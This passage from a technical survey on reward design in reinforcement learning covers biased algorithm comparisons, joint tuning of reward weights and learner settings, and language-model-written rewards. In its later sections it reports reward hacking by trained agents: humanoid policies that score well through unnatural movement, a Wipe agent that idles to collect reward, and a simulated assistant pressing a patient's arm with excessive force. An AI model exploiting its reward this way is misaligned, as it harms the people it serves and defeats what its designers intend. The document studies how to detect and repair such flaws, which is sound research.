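X scores 25 points better than Y when both use the reward tuned for X, and 25 points worse when both use the reward tuned for Y. When each algorithm uses its own reward, Y leads by 5 points.

The last row shows the same problem in an ablation. On the reward tuned for X, removing the component lowers the score from 80 to 65, so the component seems to add 15 points. With a reward tuned for the reduced algorithm, the reduced algorithm scores 78, so the component adds only 2 points. The other 13 come from using a reward that fits the complete version.

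Bias from a tuned reward can make a result more convincing if it favours the algorithm that loses. Seo and colleagues kept the PPO-tuned reward for all their experiments except the swap and the test on a real robot, so any bias from the reward should favour PPO. FastTD3 still trained faster on the walking tasks. But they measured this by return, and on the G1, FastTD3 learned a policy from that reward that they would not have put on a real robot.

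In the 15-minute recipe, the bias could favour FastSAC and FastTD3, since the researchers developed the recipe around them. Layer normalisation gave no significant gain in the May paper but made training more stable in the December one. The researchers attribute the benefit to more demanding tasks. That is plausible, but the walking reward had also changed, and they can't rule out that this change contributed unless they tune a reward for each version of the algorithm.

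### A fairer comparison

A fair comparison needs a task metric that is separate from all the rewards used. For walking, this could combine speed error, the number of falls and the smoothness of joint movements, or it could be ratings from people who don't know which algorithm produced which gait. Researchers should choose the metric before they tune any reward. Otherwise they may adjust the metric to favour the behaviour they already have.

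Each algorithm should also get the same budget for reward tuning, measured in either candidate rewards or computing time. In the sprinting study, training took about 12 hours with FastTD3 or SAC and 36 to 48 hours with PPO, so equal computing time would allow FastTD3 roughly three to four times as many candidates as PPO. Equal time is better for a team that wants a working robot soon, while an equal number of candidates is better for learning how good each algorithm can be with a suitable reward.

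Testing more candidate rewards for one algorithm than for the other can create a difference by luck alone. Suppose all candidate rewards are equally good and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of ten candidates will score about 7.7 points above the true value on average, and the best of four about 5.1. The algorithm with ten candidates therefore gets an average advantage of about 2.6 points from luck. Training the chosen rewards again with new random seeds removes this advantage. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes a two-stage procedure for hyperparameters that would work for reward weights too. Researchers first search a set of values and check that the best one isn't at the edge of the range, then run the comparison. They could also tune the settings along with the reward.

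The researchers should then train every algorithm on every chosen reward, which gives a table like the one for PPO and FastTD3 but with scores. The scores would show whether an algorithm performs better in general or only with a reward that suits it.

Finally, researchers should state the discount factors they use for training and evaluation. As Castro recommends, they should also evaluate every algorithm they compare with the same discount factor, even if the training values differ. A robot that earns 1 at every step forever has a return of about 33 at γ = 0.97 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so scoring each algorithm with its own training discount would make identical behaviour look three times better at 0.99. If the task itself involves no discounting, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* advises treating the training discount as a hyperparameter of the algorithm and scoring the undiscounted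 return. A separate task metric avoids part of this problem, but researchers still have to choose how long each trial lasts and whether early steps count more than late ones.

The computing time for this comparison depends mostly on how long each training run takes. With two algorithms, ten candidate rewards for each and three runs per candidate, the search takes 60 runs. Training both algorithms on both winning rewards with ten new seeds takes another 40. At 15 minutes per run, all 100 runs would take 25 hours on one graphics card, and somewhat longer if one of the algorithms is PPO. With the training times from the sprinting study, the same comparison between FastTD3 and PPO would take about 110 days.

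## Searching reward weights and learner settings together

Designers often tune the reward with the learner's settings fixed, then tune the settings for that reward. If the best reward depends on the settings, this can lead to a poor combination even when the designer makes no mistake at either step. The alternative is to search over both at once.

### Why tuning in turn can get stuck

Suppose a designer can choose among three weights for one reward term and three discount factors. The table gives invented scores on the task metric after training with each combination.

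| Weight | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.97 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 45 | 90 |
| Medium | 40 | 55 | 50 |
| High | 70 | 60 | 30 |

The designer starts at γ = 0.9, tries all three weights and keeps the high one, which scores 70. With the high weight, the other discount factors score 60 and 30, so γ stays at 0.9. The search stops there because the high weight is already the best at that γ. Reaching 90, with the low weight and γ = 0.99, requires changing both at once, because changing only the weight gives 20 and changing only γ gives 30.

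A designer who starts at γ = 0.97 ends at the same 70. Only one who starts at 0.99 finds the best pair.

Tuning the weight and γ one at a time finds the best pair if the one tuned first has the same best value whatever the other is. For example, if γ = 0.99 were best for every weight, the designer could settle γ first and then the weight. With 100 values for each, tuning them one at a time takes 199 training runs, while the full grid takes 10,000.

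### How the best weight moves

Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, measured this dependence in LunarLander, a simulation in which a probe has to land on a pad. Their task metric was the landing time. The reward is a sum of terms:

$$r = w_{\text{dist}}\,r_{\text{dist}} + w_{\text{leg}}\,r_{\text{leg}} - w_{\text{vel}}\,r_{\text{vel}} - w_{\text{tilt}}\,r_{\text{tilt}} - r_{\text{fuel}} + r_{\text{end}}$$

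The first two terms reward the probe for approaching the pad and touching it with its legs. The next three penalise speed, tilting and fuel use, and the last is a fixed reward for landing or penalty for crashing.

Dierkes and colleagues varied one reward weight and one PPO setting together, leaving everything else at its default. The weight was for distance, speed or tilting. The setting was the discount factor, the learning rate or GAE λ, which controls how far PPO relies on observed rewards rather than on its critic. They tried 100 values of each and trained ten agents per combination, so each pairing of a weight with a setting took 100,000 runs. For each value of the setting, they marked the weight that gave the fastest landing.

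The best distance weight varied across much of its range as the settings changed. The best speed weight varied less, and the best tilting weight mostly stayed near zero. Some weights failed at every value of the setting. The combinations of distance weight and settings that worked formed an irregular region, so a combination halfway between two good ones could fail. A designer who adjusts a good combination in small steps may therefore never reach a better one.

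The best discount factor and GAE λ changed a lot with the distance weight, but the best learning rate barely changed. A designer could therefore tune the learning rate before the distance weight and probably lose little performance. This is consistent with the gridworld result, where the best reward changed with the learning rate, because the best reward can depend on the learning rate even when the best learning rate barely depends on the reward.

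### Joint and separate searches compared

Dierkes and colleagues then ran automatic searches on LunarLander and three other tasks. In Ant and Humanoid, a simulated robot has to walk as far as possible, and in Wipe, a robot arm has to clean a table. The search method, DEHB, gives many candidates a short training run, then trains the better ones three times as long, and repeats that step once. It creates new candidates by combining earlier ones. Each candidate's score was its average task metric over three runs.

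Every search had the same budget, equal to 133 full training runs with PPO or 80 with SAC. The joint search got no extra computing time, although in LunarLander with PPO it covered both seven settings and four weights. Dierkes and colleagues repeated each search five times and trained ten new agents with each result. The table gives the medians.

| Task and algorithm | Defaults | Weights only | Settings only | Both |
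|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, PPO (lower is better) | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| LunarLander, SAC (lower is better) | 208 | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wipe, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

The joint search helped most on Humanoid. On Wipe, tuning the settings alone gave most of the improvement. Dierkes and colleagues say LunarLander and Ant generally gained nothing extra from the joint search, so the 234 for LunarLander with PPO is weaker evidence than it looks. Their best configurations support this. The one for PPO on LunarLander has a landing time of 207 and keeps all seven settings at their defaults, so it apparently came from a search over weights alone. The one for PPO on Ant keeps the default weights. With a fixed budget, a joint search can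 miss a good combination that a narrower search finds.

The joint search took little extra time. With SAC, it usually matched the best separate search after about a third of the budget, and after two-thirds in the slowest case. A full search, run in parallel on many processor cores, took about 4 hours for LunarLander with PPO, 60 hours with SAC, and 120 hours for Wipe.

Policies that landed faster were also less consistent. For PPO on LunarLander, the standard deviation in landing time across landings by the same trained policy (not across training runs) was 25% of the average after a joint search, compared with 11% at the defaults. Dierkes and colleagues therefore also ran searches that penalised this variation. The joint search then gave a landing time of 227 with 15% variation, while the search over weights alone did slightly better, at 223 and 10%. On Humanoid with SAC, the penalty cut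 the variation from 12% to 1% without reducing the distance walked.

They also tried choosing the weights at random while DEHB tuned the settings. On Humanoid with SAC, this scored 5,913, close to the full joint search's 6,033. Much of the gain may therefore come from varying the weights, even at random.

The separate searches held the other part at its default, and nobody tested spending half the budget on the weights and the other half on the settings. The results therefore support tuning both parts, but they don't measure how often tuning them in turn gets stuck. However, the separate searches benefited from defaults that were already good for these well-known tasks, which a designer with a new task wouldn't have.

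All these searches depend on a task metric that is separate from the reward. Under Wipe's default reward, an agent can earn more by keeping its sponge on the table until time runs out than by cleaning the table quickly. The policies from the joint search cleaned more than those from the settings-only search (136 compared with 132) but earned less default reward (127 compared with 134). A search that used the default reward as its metric would have ranked the settings-only policies higher, even though they cleaned less.

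### Three rewards at five discount factors

A full grid over rewards and settings is feasible if there are only a few of each. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) tested every combination of three rewards and five discount factors. Their agent adjusts the population size of a genetic algorithm as it solves OneMax, a puzzle in which the algorithm must find a hidden string of n bits using only the number of correct bits in each guess. The task metric is the number of guesses needed.

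The plain reward at each step is the increase in correct bits minus the number of guesses used. The scaled reward divides this by n. The shifted reward adds a negative constant to encourage exploration, which a formula sets from the rewards seen at the start of training. Nguyen and colleagues trained DDQN ten times on each combination. These are the results for n = 100, where lower is better throughout:

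| γ | Guesses per bit, plain | Guesses per bit, scaled | Guesses per bit, shifted | Curve area, plain | Curve area, scaled | Curve area, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.71 | 6.71 | 6.72 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| 0.99 | 6.44 | 5.84 | 5.44 | 4.32 | 3.64 | 0.34 |
| 0.995 | 5.86 | 5.76 | 5.53 | 2.10 | 1.83 | 3.02 |
| 0.9998 | 5.51 | 5.40 | 5.61 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 4.22 |
| 1 | 5.50 | 5.40 | 5.63 | 0.99 | 1.28 | 4.26 |

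The guesses per bit are for the best policy found at any point in training. A policy derived from theory needs 5.83 guesses per bit, and the best known policy needs 5.31. The curve area measures how far the agent's performance was from a theory-based baseline over the whole of training, so it penalises slow or unstable learning.

The best pair of reward and γ depends on the measure. The scaled reward at γ = 0.9998 is best by guesses per bit, and the shifted reward at γ = 0.99 is best by curve area, where smaller is better. The two differ by less than 1% in guesses per bit, but the scaled reward's curve area is three times as large. The shifted reward is therefore the better choice for someone who can't test many saved policies. At n = 300, the shifted reward at γ = 0.99 was best by both measures.

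In the same table, the shifted reward beats the scaled one by both measures at γ = 0.99 but loses by both at γ = 1. The shifted reward seems to have been fitted to γ = 0.99, the only discount factor at which the agent learned well with it. That value is Nguyen and colleagues' default, and they apparently used it in the few trials by which they set the multiplier in the shift formula.

Raising γ helps the other two rewards, probably because a run takes about 150 steps at n = 100, and at γ = 0.99 late rewards count for little. For the shifted reward, Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the constant moves the Q-values too far as γ approaches 1. However, the gradients grew about as large at γ = 0.99, where learning went well, as at higher γ.

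Another likely cause is that runs differ in length, so the constant changes the task. The best fixed shift they tried at n = 100 was −3 per step. Without discounting, this adds a penalty of about 450 over 150 steps, compared with about 590 for the guesses themselves. The agent then gains by using larger populations, which take fewer steps but may need more guesses. The distortion is smaller at γ = 0.99, where lengthening a run from 150 to 300 steps adds only about 52 to the penalty, compared with 450 at γ = 1.

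PPO mostly failed with the plain and scaled rewards at all five discount factors. Nguyen and colleagues then kept the scaled reward and spent about a week tuning seven of PPO's settings. Learning became steadier, but at n = 100 the best policy needed 6.62 guesses per bit, compared with 6.40 at the default settings. Setting γ to 1 and leaving the other settings at their defaults had given 5.97. The tuning also took the area under the curve into account, which may explain why it ended at γ = 0.986. A joint search might have found a better reward for PPO, but nobody has tried one on this task.

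### A reward that failed at the usual discount factor

In *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), changing γ alone determined whether the agents learned. At each step the agent proposes a complete recipe for a cell, and a fixed model predicts the cell's efficiency. The reward is the change in predicted efficiency from the previous recipe.

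They trained PPO, PPO with memory, and the related algorithm TRPO once each at two discount factors. All other settings stayed the same.

| Algorithm | Final predicted efficiency, γ = 0.99 | Final predicted efficiency, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 19.6% | 31.1% |
| PPO with memory | 19.6% | 31.9% |
| TRPO | 20.1% | 27.9% |

These figures are converted from the printed rewards, which are measured relative to 35%. At γ = 0.99, all three stayed near the level of random recipes.

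Zheng and colleagues offer a possible explanation. A good recipe earns a high reward now but lowers the next reward, because the next recipe has to improve on it. If M(a) is the predicted efficiency of recipe a, and the agent chooses later recipes without regard to a, then a contributes

$$M(a) - \gamma M(a) = (1-\gamma)\,M(a)$$

to the return. A recipe that is 5 points better than another therefore gains 5 points at γ = 0 but only 0.05 at γ = 0.99. PPO usually rescales such differences, so their small size need not matter by itself, but errors in the critic's estimates don't shrink with them and may hide them. Zheng and colleagues don't claim to have proved this, and one run per combination is thin evidence, although all three algorithms agree.

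Rewarding the predicted efficiency itself, instead of the change in it, would also avoid the cancellation, and it would work at any γ. A joint search could have included both this option and lowering γ.

### Searching for a reward that works with several learners

A joint search finds a good pair of reward weights and learner settings, but its objective doesn't measure how the reward performs with any other learner. In the invented grid, a perfect joint search returns the low weight with γ = 0.99, which scores 90. The same weight scores only 20 at γ = 0.9. Dierkes and colleagues advise using their best weights and settings together.

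A search for a robust reward would train each candidate with several learners A₁ to Aₘ and combine the scores. It could maximise either the average or the worst score:

$$\max_R \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} F(A_i(R)) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_R \min_i F(A_i(R))$$

Treating the three discount factors in the grid as three learners gives a different answer for each criterion:

| Weight | Best score | Average score | Worst score |
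|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 51.7 | 20 |
| Medium | 55 | 48.3 | 40 |
| High | 70 | 53.3 | 30 |

The low reward weight has the highest single score, but the high weight has the highest average, so the low weight is overfit to γ = 0.99. The medium weight has the highest worst-case score.

Judging rewards by their worst score across learners lets one learner determine the result if it does badly with every reward, as A2C did in the gridworld. Scoring each reward by how far it falls short of the best reward for the same learner avoids this, but it requires finding each learner's best reward first, which takes more computation.

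Even without that step, testing the same number of candidates on six learners would take 798 full runs instead of 133. That would take about nine days at the speed of the Humanoid search with PPO, which took 36 hours. Retuning each learner's settings for every candidate would multiply the number of runs again. A worst-case search can save time by dropping a candidate once any learner scores below the highest worst-case score found so far. The designer should also keep at least one learner out of the search to test the final reward, since a reward can overfit to six learners as well as to one.

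There seems to be no published search of this kind over several algorithms, though the gridworld data from Booth and colleagues would allow a small one without new training. The nearest experiment is in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), where Zheng, Oh and colleagues trained a neural network to produce rewards that would help an agent learn over a lifetime of many episodes. Each lifetime began with a new random policy and a task drawn from a range, so the reward could not depend on one starting point. The learned reward also worked for agents with different actions and for Q-learning, although they had trained it only with policy-gradient learners. A reward can therefore work with another algorithm without having been selected for that. But their network takes the agent's entire history as input, so the result may not extend to a short formula with fixed weights.

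*Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) instead presents a method that recomputes the reward as the agent learns. The method favours rewards that are higher for actions better than the agent's current behaviour, in states that a good policy would visit. It doesn't require knowledge of the learning algorithm, and constraints keep the good policy optimal. But it needs a good policy to start from, which a designer with a new task usually lacks.

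The best Humanoid configurations from Dierkes and colleagues suggest that a joint search may not always fit the reward closely to one learner. With PPO, distance had 71% of the total weight, staying upright had 22% and the force penalty had 7%. The corresponding shares were 66%, 26% and 8% with SAC, and 20%, 79% and 2% by default. Both searches shifted the weights in the same direction and ended with similar proportions, so part of the gain may come from a reward that works better for the task with either algorithm. Training each algorithm with the other's weights would test this.

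## Rewards revised automatically by language models or from feedback

Dierkes and colleagues searched over the weights of an existing reward formula. A language model can rewrite the formula itself, and since 2023 researchers have used language models to automate the whole cycle of proposing a reward, training on it and revising it. The automated cycle usually uses only one learner, as a human designer does.

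### How Eureka searches

Eureka, by Ma and colleagues, gives the language model GPT-4 a description of the task and the source code of the environment, without its existing reward. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python. Eureka uses PPO to train a policy on each one that runs without errors, and scores the policies with the task metric. It then sends the best reward back to GPT-4 with a summary of how each of its terms changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions. After five rounds, Eureka returns the best reward found. Ma and colleagues ran this search five times per task, for up to 400 candidates.

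In the published example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. One term of the first reward was e^(−20d), where d is the distance from the target on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 changed the 20 to 30, which lowered the term from 0.14 to 0.05 at d = 0.1. It also added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. In the printed code, this penalty is 0.2 just above the speed limit of 0.5, but it shrinks as the object spins faster, to about 0.02 at a speed of 1. Most people would call that a mistake, but the search would keep it if PPO did well with the reward as a whole.

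Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Ma and colleagues tested all the rewards with the same PPO algorithm, at settings that earlier researchers had tuned to make the expert rewards work. This favoured the expert rewards, but Eureka also had an advantage because it chose each reward by its results with that same PPO. The comparison therefore doesn't show which rewards would be better with a different learning algorithm.

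Ma and colleagues acknowledge, citing Booth and colleagues, that a reward's effectiveness depends on the algorithm and its settings. This is one reason they send GPT-4 the term-by-term summary, which lets it rewrite the terms that PPO failed to improve. The summary makes the search more efficient, but it also helps fit the reward to PPO.

### Selection with a single learner

In a simple model of this kind of selection, a reward's score is the sum of a general part, which is the same with every learner, and a specific part, which depends on the pairing of reward and learner. The two parts vary independently between candidates, and each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure). With the learner used in the search, the best of 16 candidates scores about 25 points above the average, and the best of 80 about 34 points. On average, half of this advantage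 comes from the specific part and disappears with a new learner.

A larger search therefore finds a reward that is about 17 points better with any learner, instead of 12.5. The drop after a change of learner also grows by the same amount. How much this matters depends on the size of the learner-specific part, which nobody has measured for generated rewards.

Scores also depend partly on luck in training. Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each final reward, which keeps most of this luck out of the reported results. But the new runs used the same PPO, so they could not measure how much of the score was specific to it.

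Eureka's successors mostly keep this arrangement. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, found that the average generated reward fails. They recommend running the search several times and keeping the best result, which is sensible but adds another round of selection. *VIRAL* (2025) chooses either DQN or PPO for each environment and then refines the reward with that algorithm. *MLREF* (2026) trains for 3,000 epochs on each candidate during the search and 20,000 on the final reward, so the final runs at least test whether the reward still works under longer training. These runs still use PPO with Eureka's configuration.

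### Six methods compared on 21 tasks

Published methods use different language models, tasks and training budgets, which makes their results hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* presents BIRD, a benchmark that runs 14 of them in common software. Its researchers compared six on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight. The sixth, CARD, trained only four. All methods used the same learner on a given benchmark:

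| Benchmark | Tasks | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World MT10 | 10 tasks for a robot arm | PPO at default settings |
| MuJoCo | 5 tasks, mostly simple locomotion and balance | PPO at default settings |
| Assistax | 4 tasks in which a robot helps a patient | IPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO, at tuned settings |
| HumanoidBench | Walking and crawling | FastTD3 |

The researchers chose PPO at default settings because it is a modest learner. They explain that a stronger learner solves several of the Meta-World tasks with almost any reasonable reward, which would hide the differences between rewards. This fits the conjecture of Sorg and colleagues that a less limited learner gains less from a specially designed reward. The results on these tasks therefore measure how well each method helps a weak learner. With a stronger one, the differences would probably be smaller, and the methods might rank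 differently.

REvolve, which evolves several populations of rewards, performed best on every benchmark except HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. RDA ranks its candidate rewards by a vision-language model's ratings of images of the robot, not by a simulator score. HumanoidBench was the only benchmark that used FastTD3 as the learner, so RDA's advantage there could come from the learner, the tasks or chance. Separating these would require running two learners on the same benchmark.

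The researchers also tested 30 design choices, many of them from published methods, and only four clearly helped across tasks. They then combined a few simple choices into a new search procedure, which they developed with PPO on four Meta-World tasks. Its two versions ranked first and second across all 21 tasks, and tied for first on humanoid walking with FastTD3. So a search procedure developed with one learning algorithm can work with another. However, the procedure wrote new rewards for the humanoid and selected them with FastTD3, so this result does not show whether a finished reward transfers between algorithms.

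Revision by itself may add little on easy tasks. In a separate test of Eureka, researchers divided 16 candidates into rounds in different ways, from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The division hardly mattered on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks, even though a single round involves no feedback. On the other three, a single round did worst.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

If revision brought a reward closer to a correct description of the task, the result should depend less on the learner. The BIRD researchers measured how far each generated reward was from the reference reward that comes with the environment. They used EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020).

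EPIC first removes potential-based shaping. For a step from state s to s′ with action a, it replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here S and S′ are randomly drawn states, A is a randomly drawn action, and 𝔼 is the average over them. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward changes all four terms, but the changes cancel if S and S′ have the same distribution. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over many steps, and turns it into a distance:

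$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Perfectly correlated rewards have distance 0, unrelated rewards about 0.71, and exact opposites 1. The BIRD researchers calculated distances for four methods: Eureka, RDA, CARD and a method for the racing game Gran Turismo. The correlations in the last column follow from the formula.

| Rewards compared with the reference | Distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, RDA and CARD on Meta-World | about 0.2 | 0.92 |
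| Gran Turismo method on Meta-World | about 0.3 | 0.82 |
| Random rewards on Meta-World | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| All four methods on MuJoCo | 0.3 to 0.45 | 0.60 to 0.82 |
| Random rewards on MuJoCo | 0.74 | −0.10 |

The generated rewards were much closer to the reference than random ones, but revision generally didn't bring them closer. For each of the 40 combinations of method and Meta-World task, the researchers compared the best rewards from the first and last rounds over ten searches. The distance fell significantly in one combination and rose significantly in ten. With ten searches, a sign test is significant only if at least nine change in the same direction, so chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result in 40 on average. The average increases in distance were small, at most 0.06. On MuJoCo, only CARD's rewards moved closer to the reference.

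Closeness to the reference didn't predict performance either. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo, although it reached ±0.4 on individual tasks. Distance may still matter, because nearly all the rewards compared were already fairly close to the reference. Including random rewards would probably have produced a clear correlation.

EPIC also doesn't measure much of what makes a reward suit a particular learner. As *STARC* (2023) explains, rewards that differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling have an EPIC distance of 0. A sparse reward and a well-shaped version of it can therefore have distance 0 even if PPO learns only from the second. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change the distance either, although it can help or prevent exploration, and can change the best policy if episodes end early.

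The BIRD researchers calculated the correlation over steps taken by a competent policy, so it gives little information about how the reward treats the clumsy behaviour of a new agent. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's first stage needs reward values for randomly paired states, including jumps that the environment would never produce, where a learned reward may be inaccurate.

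### Why the reference is not the designer's intent

A growing distance from the reference is less worrying because the reference isn't known to be right. To check whether high scores corresponded to good behaviour, two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 video clips of trained policies for how fully the robot completed the task and, on most clips, how natural its behaviour looked. They didn't know which method had produced each clip.

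Their completion ratings agreed well with the benchmark scores on Meta-World, with a rank correlation of 0.78, and less well on MuJoCo (0.57), Assistax (0.36) and HumanoidBench (0.26). There were only two raters, both from the research team, but some of the failures were hard to dispute. On HumanoidBench, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. One Assistax policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward while pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

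Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The BIRD researchers also wrote scripts that made the humanoid hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned comparable rewards. The scripts involve no learning, so the reference reward itself must allow such behaviour. FastTD3 may also have contributed to the policies' unnatural movement, since it produced jerky arm movements when Seo and colleagues trained with it on a PPO-tuned reward.

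A generated reward that moves away from a faulty reference could be moving towards what the designer wanted or towards another fault, and EPIC can't distinguish the two. The exploits also come from HumanoidBench and Assistax, whereas the distances come from Meta-World and MuJoCo, so the exploits don't show that the increases in distance on Meta-World were improvements.

### Tests with another algorithm

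A direct test would train several learners on each reward from a single search. *LERO* (Wei, Shan and Li, 2025) used three algorithms, MAPPO, VDN and QMIX, but generated rewards separately for each. Its tasks require teams of simulated agents to reach landmarks. MAPPO is a version of PPO for teams. VDN and QMIX learn a Q-value for each agent and combine these into a team value, VDN by adding them and QMIX with a neural network.

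Wei and colleagues had a language model write rewards and additional observations for the agents. The table gives the percentage of landmarks covered when Wei and colleagues changed only the reward. In the spread task, three agents have to cover three landmarks. In the reference task, two agents have to guide each other to the right landmarks.

| Reward | Spread, MAPPO | Spread, VDN | Spread, QMIX | Reference, MAPPO | Reference, VDN | Reference, QMIX |
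|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.0 | 38.0 | 24.0 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 29.0 |
| Generated without revision | 32.0 | 33.3 | 32.6 | 24.0 | 31.1 | 29.0 |
| Generated and revised | 32.0 | 36.6 | 34.6 | 24.0 | 38.0 | 31.1 |

In the spread task, the unrevised reward improved results for MAPPO and QMIX but made them worse for VDN. Wei and colleagues suggest that the reward conflicted with how VDN divides credit between agents. But VDN gained the most in the reference task, so any such conflict must depend on the task.

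The differences may also be due to chance. All the spread percentages fit a count out of 150, which is what 50 test episodes with three landmarks would give. VDN's drop from 38.0% to 33.3% would then be a drop from 57 landmarks to 50. If the landmarks are independent, the standard error of such a difference is about 5.5 percentage points, so a drop of 4.7 points is not clear evidence of a real difference. The gains of 8 to 9 points for MAPPO and QMIX, taken one at a time, could also be chance. Training VDN on the rewards written for MAPPO, and MAPPO on those written for VDN, would show whether each algorithm does better with its own rewards.

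In *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write code for extra state features and an additional reward, and selected the code with TD3. Both additions still helped when reused with PPO and SAC. This is encouraging, but the agents also received the extra features and the original task reward, so the generated reward wasn't tested alone. The test also can't rule out that the code was overfitted to TD3, because it doesn't compare the selected code with rejected candidates, which might have worked even better with PPO.

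Other studies change the environment. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) used numerical search with PPO to select a reward with twelve parameters. The reward transferred to one task that the search had not used. But when the researchers added a free reset action, absent during the search, learning collapsed, and the agent did worse than one trained on the task reward alone. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses PPO to learn a reward from expert demonstrations, then uses SAC to train a new policy on that reward in a maze with a different layout or on a robot with altered legs. This design changes both the learner and the environment, so a failure could come from either.

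No one seems to have published a systematic test of whether reward functions from a Eureka-style search keep their ranking when a different learning algorithm is used. Computing time is probably not the main obstacle. Judging by the published totals, a BIRD search on Meta-World took five or six hours on eight virtual processor cores. Retraining all 40 candidates with a second algorithm of similar speed would take about as long.

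### Learned rewards that could not train a new agent

Instead of writing a reward as code, researchers can train a neural network to produce one from human feedback. Someone watches two short clips of the agent and says which is better. The standard method assumes that the probability of preferring clip 1 depends on the difference between the clips' total rewards, G₁ and G₂:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_1-G_2)}}$$

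The program adjusts the network to make the observed preferences likely, trains the agent on the new reward, collects more clips and repeats the process. The agent and the reward therefore develop together, and researchers usually judge the method by how well that agent performs.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether the finished reward could also train a new agent. They used HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged simulated robot has to run forwards. A program with access to the true reward supplied 2,000 preferences between clips of 50 steps. The researchers then froze the learned reward and trained new agents on it from scratch, with the same algorithm (SAC) and settings. They varied the original agent's training length from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents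 on each, for a total of 50 new agents.

The original agents earned more true reward with larger budgets, but the new agents earned less. A researcher who looked only at the original agents would therefore have chosen the budget that produced the worst rewards for training new agents.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the clips explain this. Every budget used the same number of comparisons, but at 8 million steps most clips showed good running, while at 1 million they covered a wider range of behaviour. A reward learned mostly from good running may be a poor guide to getting from stumbling to running, which a new agent has to learn first. The researchers rescaled the learned reward for both the original and the new agents, so its scale probably wasn't the cause.

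This failure occurred even though the algorithm and settings stayed the same. Language-model searches may carry a similar risk when they use warm starts. In RDA, for instance, each candidate's policy starts from the best policy found so far. A reward could score well by improving an already competent agent, even if it couldn't train one from scratch.

A small grid experiment shows another cause more clearly. The agent earns reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original agents rarely visited the other room, so few clips came from there. The network sometimes produced very high rewards in places the clips hardly covered. McKinney and colleagues calculated a nearly optimal policy for each learned reward without training an agent. Some of these policies did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Poor learning can't explain these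 failures, so the rewards behind them were invalid.

Averaging the outputs of five networks fixed the problem in this grid, since five networks are unlikely to make the same error in the same place. All the new policies then did at least as well as the original agents. Averaging hardly changed the original agents' performance, so the difference between using one network and averaging five could not be seen from their performance alone.

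More training for the original agent doesn't always cause harm. In a simpler grid with one goal, new policies kept performing well as the budget grew. The EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards still increased after about 400,000 steps, so here too it didn't predict performance.

### Repairing a reward and retraining on it

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a faulty handwritten reward and learn a correction g from preferences:

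$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

In each round, they train a policy with PPO on the current reward and compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few expert demonstrations. The method keeps g near zero wherever the written reward ranks a pair of behaviours correctly. If the ranking is wrong, the method mainly lowers the reward for the worse behaviour. One of their four tasks is giving insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, where the written reward prioritises low treatment costs over the patient's health.

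Because of the results from McKinney and colleagues, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new policies on the repaired rewards with new random seeds. These policies were nearly optimal in the insulin, traffic and pandemic tasks. When the researchers continued training for longer than they had during the repair, performance held up in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. They recommend training for the same number of steps as during the repair, which treats the number of steps as one of the conditions under which the reward works.

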